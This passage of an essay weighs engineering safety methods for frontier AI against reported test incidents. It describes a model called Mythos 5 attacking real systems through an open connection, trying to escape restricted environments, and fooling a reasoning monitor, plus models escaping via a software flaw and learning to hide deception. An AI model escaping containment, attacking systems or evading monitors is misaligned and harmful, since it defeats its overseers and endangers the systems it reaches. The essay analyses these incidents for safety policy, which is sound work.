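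Capability thresholds would not have prevented any of this, because they determine what protection a model needs once testers know its abilities, and the accident happened during testing. The single-failure criterion would have been more useful. A reviewer applying it would have assumed that the network isolation had failed, for whatever reason, leaving a skilled hacking model connected to the internet with its safeguards off and instructions to attack. Only the model's own training could then have prevented an attack. The reviewer could have rejected that arrangement without knowing how often engineers misconfigure networks.

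A PRA could have included an open connection, which is a fairly ordinary mistake. The difficulty lies in the next step. With invented numbers, suppose that one test environment in 1,000 has an open connection and that a well-trained model attacks a real system it reaches one time in 100. The probability of an attack is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

But someone who believes the connection is closed will also tell the model that it has no internet access, which makes an attack more likely. In Anthropic's later reconstruction of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. At that rate, the probability is 0.0008, 80 times higher. An analyst would have had to notice that one mistaken belief weakened both protections.

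The same kind of link affected a monitor that Anthropic tested afterward. The monitor, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it too accepted the claim that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when researchers removed the reasoning.

Process control fits the original mistake best. Two companies misunderstood each other about a requirement, and requiring an independent check of every connection before a test would probably have caught it. But such a check would not have helped in a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorized actions.

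### Put numbers on the risk

Murray, Wisakanto and their colleagues want developers to estimate risk numerically. But the premises of probabilistic risk assessment do not hold for an AI catastrophe, because the list of accident sequences is incomplete and failure data are scarce.

Numbers are easier to get for events inside a developer's own systems. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. This rate is rough, because four of the six break-ins were against the same company in the same test and the search missed another case. But it counts real events, and a developer could track it as the NRC tracks precursors to core damage. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, so developers already have the records to do this.

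The best argument for going further is that anyone who releases a model is implicitly judging the remaining risk acceptable, whether or not they write down a figure. But a low estimate is a poor reason to remove a safeguard, because such estimates are least reliable for the worst accidents.

### Bound the worst case

Capability thresholds are a form of bounding, and Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on them for now. But the worst case for a model on general release has no clear upper limit. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, also objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named and measurable dangers, although a danger that nobody can yet measure may still be serious.

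Bounding works better for a model in a closed environment. Engineers can list what the model can reach and assume it does the most harmful thing that access allows, so they do not have to predict its behavior. Designers of a nuclear containment similarly do not have to predict which pipe will break.

The strongest objection is that a capable model can attack the barrier, whereas the steam pressure on a reactor containment does not adapt to exploit its weaknesses. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. A second barrier of a different kind would help, for example a monitor on separate equipment that cuts the connection. Closed environments also don't help customers who want a model to work on the open internet.

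### Control development and learn from incidents

OpenAI favors something close to aviation's approach. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow. This works only if careful development keeps serious errors rare, lessons from one model apply to the next, and early failures are small enough to survive.

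The training of Mythos 5 is evidence against the first premise. Anthropic trained two versions, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls the removal of the exercises a mistake. The developers had followed a process and looked at the evidence, but their tests were not sensitive enough to detect what they were giving up.

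The second premise holds in part. AI models change far faster than airliners, but some lessons seem to carry over. In simulated tests outside cybersecurity, Mythos 5 tried to escape its restricted environment in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about such results because models may behave differently in real environments.

Developers also have to find incidents before they can learn from them. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, during which the other three happened. Like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, it could have served as a warning. Reporting has since improved. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process at OpenAI for reporting safety problems internally. OpenAI also aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something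 suspicious. For the most serious alerts, it gives staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the work. That would be quick enough for a test that lasts ten hours or more, but the malicious software on PyPI did its damage in less than an hour.

The third premise held in 2026, when the known harm was limited. It is the most important premise, because learning from accidents is a poor plan if the first serious one could kill millions of people.

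### Wait until models are better understood

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* concludes that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of AI smarter than humans. Its author, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil and writes in a personal capacity, thinks people should not build such AI until they have the expertise to do it safely.

The premise that nobody understands these models well enough to predict their behavior is largely true. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, even with full access to the model and its training. The engineer also worries that training a model to pass tests for deception may instead teach it to conceal deception, so that the tests no longer detect it.

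The engineer takes the size of the risk from a survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set a limit of three in a million for the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Five percent is about 17,000 times that limit. The engineer very roughly guesses that an international ban and a massive research effort could together reduce the risk by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Even the larger reduction would leave a risk of 5×10⁻⁵, about 17 times Compton's limit. Because these figures rest on opinion, they are a better argument for caution than for any particular factor.

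The engineer also writes that mature industries do not begin operations whose safety they cannot guarantee. But the AEC licensed large nuclear reactors before it had a full-scale test of emergency cooling or an estimate of failure probability that it trusted. This is mainly a reason not to treat the early nuclear industry as a model.

The best argument against waiting, which Anthropic makes, is that a company that pauses may only hand the lead to a less careful one. This is a serious problem for a company, but much less of one for governments that can bind all developers. Even during a pause, the models people already use would need some method for handling them.

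### The case for a mixture

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of other risks, and they recommend the same for AI. In one version of their proposal, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit those risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

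The methods are worth combining because each misses different problems, as the test incidents showed. Assuming a loss of isolation would have exposed the lack of a second barrier, counting break-ins shows how often the barriers fail, and an independent check could have caught the open connection. This is a better reason than the fact that five industries mix the methods, which does not prove that the mixture made them safe.

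Touzet and colleagues see the opacity of current models as the main obstacle to strong deterministic guarantees, and they call for research into AI that developers can prove safe. Regulators can apply deterministic rules to the equipment around a model without waiting for that research. Engineers design the networks, permissions and monitors themselves, and an inspector can check whether any single failure would leave a dangerous model unrestrained. Such rules would cover training and testing fairly well. They would offer much less protection when millions of people connect a model to their own accounts and computers, because the developer controls only part of those surroundings and safety depends more on how the model itself behaves.
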